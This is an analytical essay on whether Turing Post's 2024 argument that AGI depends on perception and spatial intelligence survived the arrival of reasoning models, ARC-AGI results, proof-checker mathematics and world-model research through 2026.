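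Children first learn by sight, hearing and touch, and animals can understand people without being able to read. From this, Turing Post concluded that language doesn't directly contribute much to intelligence. It argued that language is mainly useful for communication, and that a fluent chatbot impresses people because it seems to be "talking the same language" as they are.

The newsletter then used Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, to explain why perception is so hard to engineer. The paradox is that reproducing a one-year-old's skills can take far more computing power than solving problems that adults find difficult. One reason is that people don't know how they see. A programmer who knows the best strategy for a game can write it down, and a computer can run it with little computing power even if few people understand it, but nobody can write down how they recognize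 a car. Turing Post quoted a textbook's explanation that a red car's pixels may be nearly black at night and its outline changes with the viewing angle, so a simple rule about colour or shape won't find it.

Moravec's paradox shows only that perception is difficult, which might delay AGI but doesn't mean that general intelligence requires perception. The newsletter based that stronger claim on the example of children and animals, but a machine might become intelligent in some other way, as Se had suggested in 2023. The example is also too weak to support the series' claim about vision, because people who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. At most, it shows that a mind needs some contact with the world.

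### Li, LeCun and the whole scene

Turing Post made a stronger claim in FOD#51 that May, writing that the next big breakthroughs on the way to AGI "critically depend on advancements in CV" (computer vision). This referred to the work of two researchers. One was Fei-Fei Li, known for the image collection ImageNet, who had just started a company to work on spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and reason about three-dimensional scenes and how they change. An ordinary vision program might label the mug and the table in a photograph. A system with spatial intelligence should also be able to estimate how far the mug is from the table's edge, what its hidden side looks like and what will happen if someone knocks the table.

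The other researcher was Yann LeCun, then at Meta, whose JEPA models learn by predicting missing parts of images (I-JEPA) or video (V-JEPA). During training, the software hides part of a picture. One network converts the visible part into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the hidden part's summary from the visible part's. Because it predicts a summary rather than pixels, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Training also needs no human labels, because the hidden part supplies the answer.

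Turing Post expected that this kind of perception would let an AI "plan and reason based on visual inputs". But a system that can fill in the hidden part of a photograph can't necessarily plan. To plan, it must also predict what its own actions would change, and the hidden part doesn't depend on anything it did. The newsletter also presented the two projects as more alike than they are. Li's company builds models that generate three-dimensional worlds for people to look at, whereas JEPA is designed to avoid reproducing a scene in full.

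### The o3 result

In June 2024, Turing Post wrote in FOD#57 that "ARC-AGI remains unbeaten." Each puzzle in Chollet's test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Turing Post said that systems that could solve such puzzles without extensive training data would be a crucial step towards AGI.

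The test went unbeaten for six more months. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles within the competition's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The cheaper run used six samples per puzzle and the more expensive one used 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that they cost about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, and that a person would solve one for about $5.

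Chollet thought the result important because he sees a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. The model retrieves the program that fits the prompt and runs it. This works well on familiar tasks but fails on a puzzle with a new rule, which requires combining learned pieces into a new program. In the yellow-shapes puzzle, the model would have to combine a way of finding closed shapes with a way of recolouring them. Chollet suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged them, though he admitted that he was speculating. He was more confident that running GPT-4 with more computation could not have produced these scores.

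The score is less impressive next to others that ARC Prize mentions. Years earlier, programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules could have reached up to 50%, and a large combination of low-compute competition entries had now reached 81% on a different private set. Nobody would call either generally intelligent. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the test was meant to favour systems that need little computation for a new task, whereas the successful entries of 2024 generated large numbers of candidate solutions. She suggested calling this "the bitter lesson of ARC".

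Chollet himself said that o3 wasn't AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would get over 95%. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

His forecast for o3 turned out to be generous. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that o3 scored 2.9% in April 2025, against an average of 60% for ordinary people. The comparison with his forecast is imperfect because the o3 that OpenAI released differed from the one ARC Prize tested in December, and the April score came from its medium setting. Searches turned up no 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-2 or its successor, and the April 2025 result is too old to show what current models can do.

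ARC-AGI also complicates Turing Post's argument about vision. The puzzles look visual, but ARC Prize gave them to language models as text, with a number for each colour. So o3 made its progress on this test, which the newsletter had linked to AGI, without processing any images.

### Did reasoning models change the newsletter's mind?

If they did, its later editorials should have dropped the claim about perception, or at least suggested that language models might manage without it. The first opportunity was FOD#67, a first-person editorial from September 2024 that Se probably wrote. In it, Turing Post called o1 "a significant step forward" and part of a larger system that would lead to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. As a single part, it said, o1 "doesn't have to be perfect". Much of the rest is a guess that the "o" stood for the constellation Orion, with o1 as one star and future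 models as others. The editorial doesn't mention AGI.

By contrast, Turing Post's *#81*, published on 24 December 2024, does mention AGI, saying that o3 had reopened debates about reasoning and "the elusive goal of AGI". It calls tests such as ARC-AGI "litmus tests" for the ability to abstract and generalize. Days earlier, Chollet had written that ARC-AGI was not an acid test for AGI. The two statements are compatible because they are about different things, but a reader could easily miss the difference.

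The same editorial still calls spatial intelligence "a cornerstone of AI", but for a narrower reason than in May. It now presents spatial intelligence as fundamental for systems "that need to interact with the real world", such as robots. Instead, it links the hope of "more general forms of intelligence" to neuro-symbolic methods, which combine learning from data with explicit logical rules.

A month later, Turing Post's *#85* gave a simpler account of reasoning, saying that DeepSeek had proved reinforcement learning "is all you need in reasoning". This overstates the case, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Without that text, there would have been little for the rewards to improve. The editorial makes no claim about AGI.

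These three editorials are increasingly enthusiastic about reasoning models, but none withdraws the argument of spring 2024. By about March 2026, Turing Post was making a related argument. FOD#143 opens with a topic titled "Betting on World Models", which begins with the research programme LeCun set out in 2022. Another editorial, *What comes next for AI*, says that world models are becoming a distinct field of research and will be the newsletter's "new editorial backbone".

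The emphasis had therefore moved from recognizing what is in a scene to predicting how it will change. This improves on the 2024 argument, because FOD#51 had skipped prediction, the step between perception and planning. It's less clear that reasoning models influenced the change. Turing Post tends to cover the subject when it is in the week's news. FOD#51 came out just after Li started her company, and Turing Post updated FOD#143 when LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised money. In December 2024, according to Turing Post's archive, an issue about OpenAI's video generator Sora said that spatial intelligence "just got a boost!" The newsletter does not appear to have examined whether o1 or o3 counted against its 2024 claim.

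In early 2026, Se interviewed Michael Bolin, who leads OpenAI's open-source coding agent, Codex. She wrote in Turing Post's episode notes that stronger models had clearly improved Codex, but that they couldn't yet work reliably or safely on a developer's machine without the right "harness". The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and restricts what it can touch. A useful coding agent needs one, but Se didn't present it as a requirement for AGI.

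### A body and a proof checker

Two of Se's guests in late 2025 gave their own views on what language models lack. Ben Goodger of OpenAI told Turing Post that "a brain needs a body to operate in". He meant that AGI must be able to take action, and that a browser is an environment where it can. The newsletter's introduction rephrases this as "AGI needs a body, and the browser is the first one" and describes it as OpenAI's strategic view, so the sentence shouldn't be quoted as Se's opinion. Goodger himself called the browser "a stepping stone".

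Goodger's idea of a "body" has less in common with the newsletter's 2024 argument than it may seem. That argument was about the senses, through which children learn what the world is like. Atlas can look at the screen, but it can also read a page's underlying code, which is text. Goodger advised developers to make their sites work well with screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people, because the same changes help agents. An agent that navigates the web by reading code has a body in his sense without needing to see.

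Se began her interview with Carina Hong of Axiom Math by complaining about her chatbot's arithmetic. Everyone was talking about AGI, she said, while her chatbot had told her that meals of 400, 350, 200 and 350 calories came to 800. The correct total is 1,300. This is one of her clearest remarks about AI's shortcomings since reasoning models appeared, and it isn't about perception. She didn't say which model she had used or whether it had worked through the sum first, so one wrong total is weak evidence about the best systems of the time.

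Hong told Turing Post that language models were useful as a mathematician's secretary, finding an old result in an obscure paper, but poor at producing new mathematics. She said models learn to predict the next token and to please human judges, while a mathematician doesn't accept an answer because other people like it. Checking only the final answer wouldn't solve this, because a model can reach the right number by faulty steps.

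Hong therefore wanted to combine language models with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In Axiom's design, one system proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them. Each proved conjecture goes into a store of known results, and the failures help the first system choose better problems. When Se asked whether this was the return of symbolic AI, Hong described a hybrid in which language models would supply intuition and rough sketches, and Lean would check the details.

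Hong said the main obstacle was a shortage of examples. She estimated that more than a trillion tokens of Python code existed but only about 10 million of Lean, a 100,000-fold gap. Paying experts to write more by hand would be too slow. Latent Space reports that by mid-2026 she considered the ability to write code necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and expected gaps elsewhere to hold up progress.

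### The argument in late 2026

Hong had put the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, among the most distant problems on her list. In October 2026 Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* reported that AI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

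Hong had told Se in late 2025 that machines weren't good at producing new mathematics, a judgement that soon became outdated. The proof may also support Hong's plan to pair language models with a proof checker, depending on the methods used to produce the proof. Searches turned up no comment from Se on the proof.

The way reasoning models work weakens the 2024 argument more than any single proof does. Turing Post had treated language mainly as a means of communication. But a reasoning model improves its answers by writing out intermediate steps, and a Lean proof is itself a text, so much of the thinking in mathematics can be done in language. Turing Post could still answer that mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because everything relevant to a proof can be written down, which isn't true of a crowded kitchen.

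Moravec's paradox has held up better, although the evidence is older. In December 2024 Turing Post reported that o3 had "shattered math and science benchmarks", yet the following April o3 failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ordinary people found much easier. So tasks that are easy for people can still be hard for a machine. But o3 received the puzzles as text, so its failure wasn't due to vision and doesn't support the newsletter's narrower claim that perception is the difficult part.

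Robots are a more direct test of the claim that AI needs spatial intelligence. According to Turing Post's episode notes, Se and Spencer Huang, Nvidia's product lead for robotics software, discussed why data is the biggest bottleneck in robotics and how robots can learn physics in simulation. The problem is similar to Hong's shortage of Lean data. The web has plenty of text but few records of how hard a hand must grip a wet glass. Language models may have advanced faster partly because text was easier to collect, which wouldn't show that language matters more than perception for intelligence.

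The 2024 claim is also harder to test now, because current models take in images as well as text. This shift had already begun when the newsletter made its argument, and Turing Post's issue on o1 also reported a new model from the French company Mistral that could process both. If a successor to today's chatbots becomes AGI, Turing Post can say that it was right about "solely", but the claim would have ruled out very little, because almost nobody still builds leading models from text alone. A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from images, using tasks that involve no pictures. If the model trained on images also reasoned better about words, that would give some support to the comparison with children.

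The stronger claim in FOD#51, that the next breakthroughs depended on computer vision, has held up less well. The biggest advances of the following two years included reasoning models and AI mathematics, and neither depended on better vision. Li's approach has meanwhile produced working systems. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists a world model called Atlas, announced in September 2026, and a July 2026 project to train robots in generated worlds. These are the kind of products she promised, but they don't show whether AGI requires them.

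Some vision researchers still think AGI needs something close to them. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, Angjoo Kanazawa says that AGI won't be possible until a system can take in a continuous stream of images, update its understanding and act on it. She expects language models to remain as an "interface" to a world model that remembers where things are and how they change. Turing Post described much the same role for language in 2024. Kanazawa's requirement is harder to meet than adding pictures to a chatbot, because the system has to keep learning from what it sees after its developers finish training it.
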